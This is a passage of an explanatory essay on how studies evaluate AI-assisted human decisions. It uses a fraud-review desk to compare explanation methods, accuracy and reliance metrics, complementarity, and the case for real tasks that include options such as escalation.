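# How to evaluate human-AI decision-making, and why studies should measure the options people really have, such as deferring to an expert

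## What studies of human-AI decisions measure

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after seeing an AI system's output on the case. Doctors, judges and fraud analysts all make them. To study such decisions, researchers give people cases to decide, vary what the system shows, and compare the results. Often they want to know whether people decide better when the system also shows an explanation of its output.

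*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes fraud review at a large e-commerce merchant. A random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) gives every transaction a fraud score between 0 and 1000. The merchant's system automatically approves transactions below 500 and declines those above 617. Human analysts review the transactions in between, plus some others that the merchant's own rules flag. The analyst sees the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's apparent location and the history of the card or account. The analyst then has three options, which make up their action set: approve, decline, or escalate to a senior analyst, who will usually investigate further or contact the customer. Escalation is much more likely to lead to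 the right decision, but it takes a lot of time.

### What the explanation shows

The explanation on the analyst's screen is a short list. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested a six-line version at the same merchant. Each line names one feature, meaning one of the model's inputs, such as the time since the last transaction, and the most influential feature comes first. Green marks a feature that pushed the score towards "legitimate", and red marks one that pushed it towards "fraud". This kind of list is called a feature attribution because it divides the model's score for one case among the inputs. It describes the model, not the customer, so a red line beside the shipping address means that the address raised the score, and the analyst still has to judge whether the address is suspicious.

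Three methods for producing such lists recur in this literature.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the model as a black box. It makes many altered copies of the transaction, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's few coefficients are the explanation, and they describe the model's behaviour only near that transaction.

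*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which starts from the model's average output, adds the features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. The size of each change depends on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The resulting contributions add up exactly to the difference between the average output and the score. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes TreeSHAP, a fast and exact version for tree-based models.

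TreeInterpreter works only on decision trees and forests. It follows the transaction down each tree and, at every split, credits the tested feature with the change in the share of fraud among the training cases on that branch. It then averages the credits over all the trees.

*Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues, 2013) calculates the TreeInterpreter sum for a toy forest of two trees that distinguishes two species of iris. For one flower, the forest starts from a probability of 0.5 that it is *virginica*. Sepal width adds 0.125 and petal length, the deciding feature, subtracts 0.625, so the final probability is zero.

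TreeInterpreter in effect does SHAP's calculation for only one order of the features, the order in which the tree tests them. This shortcut can mislead, as Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They built two small trees in which a cough matters more to the second model than to the first, yet TreeInterpreter gives it less credit in the second. On the merchant's data, Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter had only 53% of their listed features in common. LIME used just 34 of the 111 available features, and one of those appeared in about 90% of its lists. Any finding about "explanations" is therefore a finding about a particular method and the way it was shown.

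### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose an analyst settles 1,000 transactions, of which 150 are fraudulent, without escalating any. The counts here are invented.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst declines | 75 (true positives) | 85 (false positives) |
| Analyst approves | 75 (false negatives) | 765 (true negatives) |

A table like this is a confusion matrix, and the usual measures all come from it. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, 840 of 1,000, or 84%. Recall is the share of the fraud that the analyst caught, 75 of 150, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate transactions that the analyst declined, 85 of 850, or 10%. Precision is the share of declined transactions that were fraudulent, 75 of 160, or 47%. The base rate is the share of all transactions that were fraudulent, 150 of 1,000, or 15%.

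Now give the same analyst a batch in which half the transactions are fraudulent, and hold recall and the false positive rate where they were. The analyst catches 250 of 500 frauds and wrongly declines 50 of 500 honest customers. Accuracy falls from 84% to 70%, and precision rises from 47% to 83%, though the analyst is exactly as good as before. In general:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

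Someone who approved everything would score 85% on the first batch, one percentage point higher than our analyst, while catching no fraud. On the second batch, they would score 50%. This matters for the two fraud studies, because Jesus and colleagues resampled their transactions to a base rate of 50%, while Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the actual 15%. We can't use the formula to convert one study's accuracy into the other's, because people who see fraud in half of their cases may well look for it differently, which would change their recall and false positive rate.

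Researchers sometimes choose among these measures for convenience. Jesus and colleagues preferred accuracy, recall and the false positive rate to precision because experimenters know the denominators of those three in advance and can calculate how many transactions they need. The denominator of precision is the number of transactions the analysts decline, which is unknown until the analysts finish.

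Confusion-matrix metrics leave out cost and escalation, which both matter on the fraud desk. They count a missed fraud and a wrongly blocked customer as one error each, whether the sale was worth $20 or $2,000. An operational metric instead measures what the organisation gains or loses from the decisions. The confusion matrix also has no row for escalation, so a researcher who lets analysts escalate has to drop those transactions, count them as declines, or credit the analyst with the senior colleague's decision. Each choice gives a different accuracy.

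Many researchers also measure reliance, or how far people's decisions follow the AI's advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. Even among these, more studies measured accuracy (16) than over-reliance (13). In 20 of the 22, people first decided alone, then saw the advice and could change their decision, so researchers could see who switched and whether switching improved the decision. The main schemes in the review mark the first decision, the advice and the final decision each as correct or incorrect. They have no category for a transaction that someone escalates to an expert, because escalating is neither correct nor incorrect under these schemes.

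Other measures concern what users think and understand. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) discusses how to measure whether an explanation is good on its face, whether it satisfies users, how well they understand the system, whether they trust it appropriately, and how well person and system perform together. Its working hypothesis is that good explanations help users understand the system, and that this understanding leads to appropriate trust and better performance. A study that measures only satisfaction does not test this hypothesis.

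### Three directions of deferral

Deferral means handing a case to another decision-maker instead of deciding it. Escalation is deferral from one person to someone more senior, as when the analyst passes a transaction to a senior colleague.

An AI system can also hand a case to a person. The merchant's score band is a crude version of this, in which the system decides transactions that score above or below the band and passes those within it to analysts. Research on "learning to defer" replaces the fixed band with a rule learned from data. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018 that such hand-overs could make the human and AI together more accurate and fair. Mozannar and Sontag in 2020 then treated the prediction and the decision to hand over as a single learning problem. The rule has to account for the expert's performance as well as the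 model's, since there is little point in handing over a case that the expert is more likely to get wrong.

People can also delegate a case, letting the AI decide it alone. In the experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more when they believed more strongly that the AI would be right. A study can also offer a middle option. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), 56 participants from the Politecnico di Milano judged AI answers about seven videos and each time chose one of three ordered policies for letting the AI summarise a similar video. Under the middle policy, they would use the AI but check its output themselves. These choices were stated intentions about a hypothetical video, so actual behaviour could differ.

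The merchant's process includes escalation and the hand-over from model to analyst, but not delegation, because an analyst can't send a transaction back for the model to decide. Many experiments include no deferral of any kind. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), for example, 48 online participants decided parole cases and could only grant or deny parole.

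### Three kinds of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations of explanations by how close they come to real use. Much of the later argument uses their terms.

A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal measure to stand in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses, and scores the method on it. Lundberg and colleagues compared TreeSHAP with other methods on 21 such measures. Doshi-Velez and Kim think the approach fits best where experiments with people have already validated the general type of model. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

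A human-grounded evaluation asks real people, often lay people, to do a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, or look at a case and its explanation and predict the model's output. On the fraud desk, this would mean asking online volunteers to guess from the six coloured lines whether the score was high. Such a study is cheap, can be large, and shows whether people can follow the explanation, but it doesn't consider whether the transaction was really fraudulent.

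In an application-grounded evaluation, the people who normally do the work do it within the real application, as when doctors diagnose patients or fraud analysts review transactions. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include studies in which domain experts do a shorter or partial version of the task, so application-grounded studies can differ considerably. The two fraud studies are both presented as application-grounded, but the earlier one gave professional analysts real transactions with no way to escalate them, while the later one restored that option.

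### Arms, controls and the incremental effect

An experimental arm is the set of cases or people that get one particular screen. A control is an arm that serves as the baseline for another. In the fraud case, analysts in the natural arms see the transaction data alone, the data with the score, or the data with the score and an explanation. The parole experiment has the same structure, with unaided decisions, decisions with an AI recommendation, and decisions with a recommendation and an explanation.

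The incremental effect of an explanation is the difference between people's performance with the score and explanation and their performance with the score alone. Suppose analysts get 70% of cases right from the data alone, 80% with the score, and 80% with the score and explanation. A researcher who left out the score-only arm would credit "explainable AI" with a ten-point gain that came entirely from the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues find this gap in a 2018 trial by Lundberg, Nair and others, in which five anaesthetists tried to anticipate dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with the prediction and explanation than unaided, but the trial had no arm with the prediction alone, so nobody can tell what the explanation added. Even a study with all these arms can't show whether an effect comes from the explanation's content or its mere presence on the screen.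 A placebo arm can address that, for instance one with an "explanation" built from irrelevant details such as the last digits of an internet address.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, put the comparison in the language of causal inference. Showing information is an intervention on the decision-maker. It can't change whether the transaction is fraudulent, only what the analyst does about it. If *r*₀(*x*) is the expected loss on a case with features *x* when the analyst doesn't see the information, and *r*₁(*x*) the expected loss when the analyst does, the value of the information is

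VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)

To isolate the effect of the explanation, the analyst must see the score in both conditions. The explanation's value can be negative, since extra information may distract or mislead. The analyst either sees the explanation or doesn't on any one occasion, so experimenters can't observe both losses for the same decision and instead compare averages between arms. The formula also doesn't specify which loss to use. Giacchetta and colleagues mostly use the simplest one, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the person can only choose a label. If the loss were measured in dollars and minutes and the analyst could also escalate, the same explanation on the same transactions could have a different value, even one of the opposite sign.

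### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about how much of the fraud desk an experiment must reproduce to show that an explanation is useful. They disagree about the task (real transactions, or guessing the model's output), the people (analysts, or volunteers), the options (all three, or only approve and decline) and the measure (accuracy, reliance, satisfaction or money). Researchers commonly choose the more convenient setup. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI.

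Researchers have a good reason to use convenient tasks, since simple ones allow large samples and results that others can compare. Some critics want studies to use the real task with the real users. Others want researchers to define the decision problem formally before recruiting anyone, or to meet the standards of randomised trials. The two fraud studies illustrate the disagreement. In both, the same three analysts used the same explanation methods at the same merchant, but the researchers reached different conclusions after changing the base rate, the options and the measure of success.

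## The case for simplified tasks and standard measures

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an explanation stops fraud analysts from accepting a model's bad advice. In live work, the merchant may not learn which transactions were fraudulent until weeks later, and skilled analysts are few and expensive. If the model is right 95% of the time, it gives bad advice on only about 50 of every 1,000 transactions reviewed, and the researcher must divide those 50 among the experimental groups. Adding bad advice on purpose would let real frauds through and block real customers.

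Researchers who use past cases know the right answers from the start and can decide when the AI errs. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analyse four studies of clinicians, three of which used a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers had set at 70% or 80%. In one study, on heart tracings, a cardiologist wrote the "AI" explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not quite relevant, which would be unethical with patients in a clinic.

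This control also lets researchers change one thing at a time. Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025), in *Guidance Source Matters*, asked people to pick the relevant columns of an unfamiliar dataset for a business report. Anyone who requested all ten available suggestions got seven relevant ones and three irrelevant ones. The only difference was whether the suggestions were attributed to an AI, a human expert, a group of analysts, or no source. People who thought the suggestions came from an AI reported both more benefit and more regret afterwards. The quality of the advice can't explain this difference, because it was the same for every attribution.

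Participants who are cheap to recruit matter because small effects take many decisions to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 1,250 decisions in each arm, and more if the same people make many of them. Online volunteers can supply these quickly. Lay people also suit questions about people in general, such as whether they follow advice more readily when it comes with a reason. Researchers can also use them to screen twenty explanation formats before taking up any of an analyst's time, and can test separately whether lay people's results predict what professionals do.

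Shared measures let reviewers combine results across studies. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. People with AI often did better than people alone, but on average they didn't beat the better of the two working alone. Compared with that baseline, the combination did significantly worse on prediction tasks and better on creative ones, such as producing text or images. To find this pattern, the reviewers needed every experiment to measure the performance of the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Narechania and colleagues' task had no known right number of columns, so they had to devise their own measures, which makes their results harder to compare with those of other studies.

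### The usual measures on one set of answers

Suppose an analyst reviews ten past transactions and can only approve or decline each one. The analyst first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, then makes a final decision.

| Transactions | First decision | AI's advice | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | right | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
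| 2 | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | right | wrong | wrong |

The analyst alone is right seven times out of ten, and so is the AI. The final decisions are right eight times out of ten. The usual reliance measures are as follows.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 7/10 = 70% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the advice ÷ first decisions that differed from it | 3/6 = 50% |
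| Over-reliance | wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 1/3 = 33% |
| Under-reliance | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 1/7 = 14% |
| Weight of advice | \|final − first\| ÷ \|advice − first\| | numerical answers only |

Weight of advice requires a numerical estimate rather than a yes-or-no answer. If the analyst first puts the probability of fraud at 20%, the AI's estimate is 80%, and the analyst then moves to 50%, the analyst has moved 30 of the 60 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. With yes-or-no answers, each disagreement scores 1 if the analyst switches and 0 otherwise, so the average is the switch fraction.

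Campagner and colleagues object that agreement doesn't measure reliance. In four of the seven cases where the final decision matches the advice, the analyst had already made the same decision before seeing the advice. The switch fraction avoids this problem, but it counts good and bad switches alike, and researchers don't always calculate it the same way. Campagner and colleagues divide by the six disagreements in one place and by all ten recommendations in another, which would give 50% and 30% here.

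The switch fraction and weight of advice also require people to decide before they see the AI's advice, and people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real settings have no such first decision. The merchant's analysts, for instance, see the fraud score along with the transaction. Agreement, over-reliance and under-reliance can still be measured there.

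### Following advice and telling good advice from bad

Schoeffer and colleagues want to separate how much people follow advice from how well they choose which advice to follow. They start by sorting final decisions into four groups. A person can follow right advice (correct adherence), follow wrong advice (wrong adherence), override wrong advice (correct override) or override right advice (wrong override). As shares of all decisions, these add up in three ways:

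adherence = correct adherence + wrong adherence

AI accuracy = correct adherence + wrong overrides

final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overrides

For the analyst above, the four shares are 60%, 10%, 20% and 10%, so adherence is 70%, AI accuracy is 70% and final accuracy is 80%.

Each level of adherence allows a range of final accuracy. The analyst overrode three of the ten recommendations, and three of the ten were wrong. If the analyst had overridden exactly the wrong ones, accuracy would have been 100%. If all three overrides had replaced correct recommendations, the analyst would have lost three right answers and kept three wrong ones, for an accuracy of 40%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows less than 80% of its advice must do worse than the AI alone, even if they override every wrong recommendation.

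Now take someone who can't tell good advice from bad. If *A* is adherence and *p* is AI accuracy, their expected accuracy is

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*)

With a 70% accurate AI, this person averages 50% when following half the advice and 66% when following nine-tenths of it. The 16-point rise comes from adherence alone, not better judgement. Someone who overrode three of the ten recommendations at random would still have an 18% chance of beating the AI, so the analyst's score of 80% is weak evidence of skill. A larger sample doesn't always solve this problem. Schoeffer and colleagues put the chance at 31% over 100 cases when the AI is right 60% of the time and the person follows 95% of its advice, because the outcome depends on only five overrides.

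Their measure of the quality of reliance, *Q*, locates the final accuracy within the possible range:

*Q* = (final accuracy − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

The analyst scores (80 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or 0.67. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation that would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy. Both are tested on people who start with 50% adherence, 50% accuracy and a *Q* of 0.5, and both raise accuracy to 60%. With the first, people reject all the bad advice and much of the good, so adherence falls to 30% and *Q* rises to 1. With the second, people accept all the bad advice and wrongly override a little of the good, so adherence rises to 90% and *Q* falls to 0.

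Schoeffer and colleagues also mistakenly describe *Q* as independent of AI accuracy, and so suitable for comparing studies. AI accuracy determines its lowest and highest possible values. They calculate a *Q* of 0.29 for people who saw static explanations in a 2021 study by Liu, Lai and Tan, and 0.53 for people who saw no explanations in a 2024 experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl. Random overriding would have produced about 0.33 in the 2021 study and 0.43 in the 2024 experiment. The 2024 group did choose better which recommendations to override, but by less than the difference in *Q* suggests.

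### What the newer frameworks add

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) includes a better measure for that comparison, the reliance slope. This is the share of right advice that people accept minus the share of wrong advice they accept. It is zero on average for anyone who can't tell right advice from wrong, whatever the AI's accuracy. For the ten transactions it is 6/7 − 1/3, or 0.52. The slope calculated from Schoeffer and colleagues' figures is −0.02 for Liu, Lai and Tan's participants and 0.17 for the other group.

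The slope belongs to the reliance and interaction family, one of Lee's four families of measures, which also covers how long people take to accept or override advice. The outcome family includes the gain in accuracy over the person alone and over the AI alone. It also includes avoidable error, the share of cases in which the final answer was wrong even though the person's first answer or the AI's was right. In the ten transactions, one or the other was always right, so both final mistakes were avoidable. The safety and harm family counts right answers that turn wrong after the advice (one in ten here) separately from wrong answers that turn right (two in ten). It also covers escalations and failures to escalate when the rules required it. The learning and readiness family covers whether people's reliance improves over sessions and whether the improvement lasts when the task or model version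 changes, which can't be measured in a single session.

Lee defines most of these measures so that an organisation could calculate them from its own logs, and hopes they will make benchmarks comparable. Lee presents the taxonomy without new data and calls it a starting point that needs validation in each field.

Campagner and colleagues use data from 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. They focus on influence, meaning whether the AI's output changes what people think. Their influence index is the agreement between people's final answers and the AI's, corrected for chance, minus the same figure for people's first answers. Final answers agreed with the AI 71% of the time in the study of knee scans and 72% in the study of spinal X-rays, but the index was zero for the knee scans and 0.27 for the X-rays. The radiologists reading knee scans were right 79% of the time unaided, about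 as often as the AI, and switched to its answer in only 3% of cases. They also missed chances to improve, as the odds of their keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice were about seven times the odds of their switching to the correct one.

Comparing agreement rates would have hidden all this, which is a good argument for the richer measures. But these must be interpreted carefully too. The X-ray study involved only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. AI support doubled the odds of a correct answer, yet the score for "appropriate influence", which is supposed to show whether people rely on the AI better than chance, was negative (−0.22). One reason may be that a doctor who was right from the start and received correct advice counts towards this score only if their confidence rises.

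### Complementarity as a goal

Researchers often treat complementarity as the test of success. In Ferrario and colleagues' definition, a person and an AI achieve it when their joint loss is lower than the loss of either alone:

*L*(team) < min{*L*(human), *L*(AI)}

The loss can be the error rate. The ten transactions qualify because the final error rate is 20%, lower than the 30% that the analyst and the AI each had alone. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the team beat the AI. Under their version, a team would count as a success if the analyst was right 85% of the time alone and 80% of the time with a 70% accurate AI, even though the advice made the analyst less accurate.

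Ferrario and colleagues think that even the stricter version is a poor goal on its own. It has little theory behind it to explain how a person and an AI should combine their judgements. It can be measured only once the right answers are known, so it can't help an analyst with the transaction on the screen. Because it is relative, a very inaccurate person and AI can achieve it by being slightly less inaccurate together. A gain on average can also hide a loss for some group of people, and a tiny gain that took hours of extra work counts the same as a large one that took little.

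They give complementarity a more modest role, as evidence that a process is reliable. A patient or a regulator who can't check a decision can ask whether the process behind it has a good record, and past complementarity is one sign of this, alongside validation, training and monitoring. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A person who defers to a perfect AI can't improve on it, for instance, but may still be part of a reliable process. In one of their examples, a forensic examiner and a voice-comparison tool each do well alone and slightly better together, but every extra round of checking takes scarce time and delays court cases, so the laboratory sensibly doesn't pursue the small gain.

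To account for such costs, they subtract the cost of the interaction from the gain:

net gain = min{*L*(human), *L*(AI)} − *L*(team) − λ*c*

Here *c* is the cost, for example in minutes, and λ is the improvement that the institution demands per unit of cost. Suppose the ten transactions took 30 extra minutes and the merchant demands half a percentage point of accuracy per minute. The ten-point gain is then less than the 15 points required. Another merchant could choose a lower λ and reach the opposite conclusion, so Ferrario and colleagues want researchers to report and justify the value.

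### Error costs and escalation

Ferrario and colleagues' loss could be in dollars, but the reliance measures, like the confusion-matrix metrics, leave out the cost of each error. Schoeffer and colleagues offer a variant based on the F-score (a weighted combination of precision and recall) that can penalise accepting wrong advice more than rejecting right advice. This doesn't capture the merchant's costs, because accepting wrong advice can mean either approving a fraud or blocking an honest customer, and the weight is the same for every transaction. Defenders of standard measures can reply that prices and procedures differ between merchants, and that leaving them out makes comparison possible.

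Leaving out other options has stranger effects. Suppose the analyst escalates the two transactions that went wrong, and a senior colleague decides both correctly. The merchant now has ten right decisions out of ten. But Schoeffer and colleagues' four groups don't cover escalated cases, and Lee's formulas compare the analyst's final decision with the right answer and with the advice. If the researcher records "escalate" as the final decision, it matches neither, so accuracy stays at 80%. Over-reliance falls to zero, while under-reliance stays at 14%, as if the analyst had dismissed good advice instead of asking for help. If the researcher drops the two transactions, accuracy rises to 100% and the results leave out the senior colleague's time. Lee's separate escalation rate would be 20%, but it would also be 20% if the analyst had escalated the two easiest transactions.

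## The case for the real task, real users and real options

In *Explainable machine learning for public policy* (2023), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues looked for well-designed studies in which an explanation method had improved a real decision, and found none. They had worked on more than 100 projects with governments and nonprofits, where the users included social workers and employment counsellors. Most researchers had tested explanations on volunteers and benchmark datasets, which gave little indication of whether the explanations would help people in such jobs. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore call for application-grounded studies, which require a real task with measures that reflect its purpose, the people who normally do the task, real data, and a way to isolate what the explanation adds.

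### What each requirement prevents

The measure has to reflect the purpose of the decision. Suppose an explanation leads fraud analysts to approve ten more honest $20 orders and one more $2,000 fraud. They get nine more decisions right on balance, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would recommend the explanation, but the merchant gains $200 in sales and loses $2,000 worth of goods. Some studies don't include a decision at all. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, in which many people used real data to value real estate, because it didn't establish what anyone would decide with the valuations.

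Real users matter because their expertise affects how much an explanation can help. Pointing out a mismatched shipping address may help a volunteer who would never have checked it, but not a fraud analyst who had already noticed it. A study of volunteers would overstate the benefit to analysts in that case. It could also understate the benefit if only an analyst would know how to use the hint. Some studies involve no users. In 2015, Caruana and others built a readable model of pneumonia risk from real data, but they didn't test whether it helped doctors make decisions.

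Unrealistic data can reverse a result. Suppose an explanation makes analysts more suspicious, which raises their recall by 10 percentage points and their false positive rate by 5, whatever the base rate. Accuracy then rises by 2.5 points if the base rate is 50% (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5), but falls by 2.75 points at the merchant's actual base rate of 15% (0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 5).

The last requirement covers the hypotheses, the arms, the number of cases and the statistical analysis. Its main purpose is to stop researchers from crediting the explanation with a gain that came from the model's prediction.

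Amarasinghe and colleagues sketch a trial that would meet all four requirements. A county mental health centre can offer help to about 100 people a month. A model predicts which people released from jail in the past two years will be jailed again within 12 months, and clinicians decide whom to contact. The trial uses historical cases, so the outcomes are known. It has the usual three arms, ranging from records alone to records with a score and an explanation. It measures precision, the share of people chosen by the clinicians who did return to jail, because a place given to someone who wasn't at risk is wasted.

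Precision is a confusion-matrix metric, so Amarasinghe and colleagues don't reject such metrics where they fit the purpose. Even here the fit is imperfect, because the county wants fewer people to return to jail, and the people at highest risk may not be the ones outreach would help most.

### The arm missing from the anaesthesia trial

The trial of five anaesthetists that Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise meets most of these requirements. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues describe it in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017, published in a journal in 2018). They replayed data from real operations, and the doctors rated the risk that the patient's blood oxygen would fall too low, for 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each doctor had the system's help on half of the cases, and the order was random.

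The results are areas under the curve (AUCs). An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which oxygen fell got a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| | Before surgery | During surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with data alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Doctors with data and prediction | not tested | not tested |
| Doctors with data, prediction and explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |
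| Model alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

During surgery, the system raised the doctors' AUC from 0.66 to 0.78, but the trial doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. If doctors given only the prediction would have scored 0.72, the explanation accounts for half of the gain. If they would have scored 0.78, it added nothing. If they would have simply repeated the model's number, they would have scored 0.81, and the explanation made their performance worse.

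Lundberg and colleagues thought explanations would be useful partly because they point to causes that a doctor can change, such as a drop in the volume of each breath. But the doctors in the trial only rated risk and couldn't adjust the ventilator. Even with a prediction-only arm, the trial couldn't have shown whether the explanation helped them choose what to adjust. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) recommends that developers say which actions they expect each piece of information to support, and then check whether users take them.

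The cases weren't fully realistic either. Lundberg and colleagues chose moments during surgery so that oxygen fell within five minutes in about a third of them, but their national estimates imply only about one such fall for every two operations. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize the first fraud study for raising the base rate in this way, but they focus on the missing arm when they discuss the anaesthesia trial.

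In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) found no standardised framework for evaluating such systems in anaesthesia, and reported that prediction models remain largely unused at the bedside.

### XAI Test, step by step

Jesus and colleagues developed XAI Test (XAI is short for explainable AI), a five-step procedure that includes the comparison missing from the anaesthesia trial. They used it for the first fraud study.

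1. State the hypotheses. Jesus and colleagues had six: that the score improves analysts' performance, that explanations improve it, that explanation methods differ in their effects, that analysts perceive the methods differently, and that explanations and scores each make analysts agree more.
2. Design the experiment, including the users, cases, model, explanation methods and measures. All the explanations had the same six-line format, so that analysts would respond to the content and not the layout.
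3. Choose the statistical tests, the error rates and the smallest effect worth detecting.
4. Run three stages, adding first the score and then the explanation to the transaction data.
5. Apply the tests to the results.

The measures were accuracy, recall, the false positive rate and decision time. After each transaction with an explanation, analysts also rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it covered the relevant information, helped them decide faster and was useful.

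To measure agreement, Jesus and colleagues gave about one in eight transactions to all three analysts. They used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If every analyst declines 20% of transactions, two of them will agree 68% of the time by chance (0.2² + 0.8²). If they actually agree 80% of the time, kappa is 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38.

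The statistical tests depend on the type of measure. For right-or-wrong measures such as accuracy, a chi-squared test compares the counts in each arm with the counts expected if the arms didn't differ. A few very slow cases skew decision times, so Jesus and colleagues used tests that compare the ranks of the times instead of their averages. They first tested all the arms together and then compared pairs of arms.

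Testing many pairs makes false alarms more likely. At the study's 10% significance level, three independent comparisons would produce at least one false alarm 27% of the time if nothing had any effect. The Holm-Bonferroni correction reduces this risk. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 3.3%, the next below 5% and the last below 10%, and the researcher stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

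XAI Test took analysts through the stages in a fixed order so that they could get used to each new piece of information, but differences between stages could also come from practice or fatigue. In the anaesthesia trial, Lundberg and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing assisted and unassisted cases in random order, but they did not test all three levels of information. A better design would test all three in random order, though an analyst who has just seen several explanations may then look at the next transaction differently even without one.

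XAI Test also doesn't guarantee realistic options. Jesus and colleagues recognise that different users can take different actions, but their procedure doesn't include offering those actions. Even Amarasinghe and colleagues, who restored escalation in the second fraud study, don't list its absence among the major simplifications of the first. They name only the base rate and the measures.

Leaving out the option to escalate could hide a real benefit of explanations. Suppose an explanation shows analysts that the model's score depends on a feature they know to be unreliable. At work they would escalate the transaction, but in an experiment where they must approve or decline it, they may guess, and the explanation will seem useless.

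### Starting from a use case

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2021) argue that many of these problems start earlier, when researchers build explanation methods to meet technical objectives and then recommend them for broad purposes that the objectives don't address. They propose a three-step workflow for matching each method to a narrow, well-defined use.

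*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a workflow for testing whether explanation methods are useful. Researchers first define a concrete use case, often with experts in the field. They then choose which methods to test, including alternatives that aren't explanations. Finally, they compare the methods. They start with simplified tasks, which are easier to run and can eliminate weak candidates but don't settle whether a method is useful, and end with a study of real users.

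One of the cheap tests, a simulated user evaluation (SimEval), replaces the user with a machine-learning model. Researchers train the model on what an analyst would see (the transaction, the score and the explanation) and on whether the transaction was fraudulent, then check how well it detects fraud in new cases. If it does no better with the explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little extra information about fraud. A poor result isn't conclusive, because an explanation could still help a busy analyst by drawing attention to something already on the screen. Chen and Talwalkar recommend SimEvals for screening, but not as a replacement for user studies.

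They also applied the workflow to peer review, where conference organisers must match submitted papers to suitable reviewers. They worked with a peer review expert to design a simplified matching task for stand-in participants. Participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods made worse decisions than those who saw only the model's scores, even though most found the highlights helpful. A third group used a method that didn't explain the model but highlighted passages in the candidate documents that resembled the text to be matched. This group did better than both others, which a comparison of explanation methods alone would not have shown.

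Chen and Talwalkar conclude from the peer-review and fraud projects that existing explanation methods aren't useful for decision-making. Two applications are too few to support such a broad conclusion, especially as the peer-review evidence comes from a simplified task with stand-in users. Chen and Talwalkar plan to test their own method in more realistic settings.

### Benefits beyond the AI's own task

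Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that in medicine the AI and the person often have different tasks, whereas the work so far assumes they have the same one. A model might predict whether a patient will die within a year, while the doctor has to choose a treatment. Researchers still tend to measure trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task, which Sivaraman and colleagues call TRAP.

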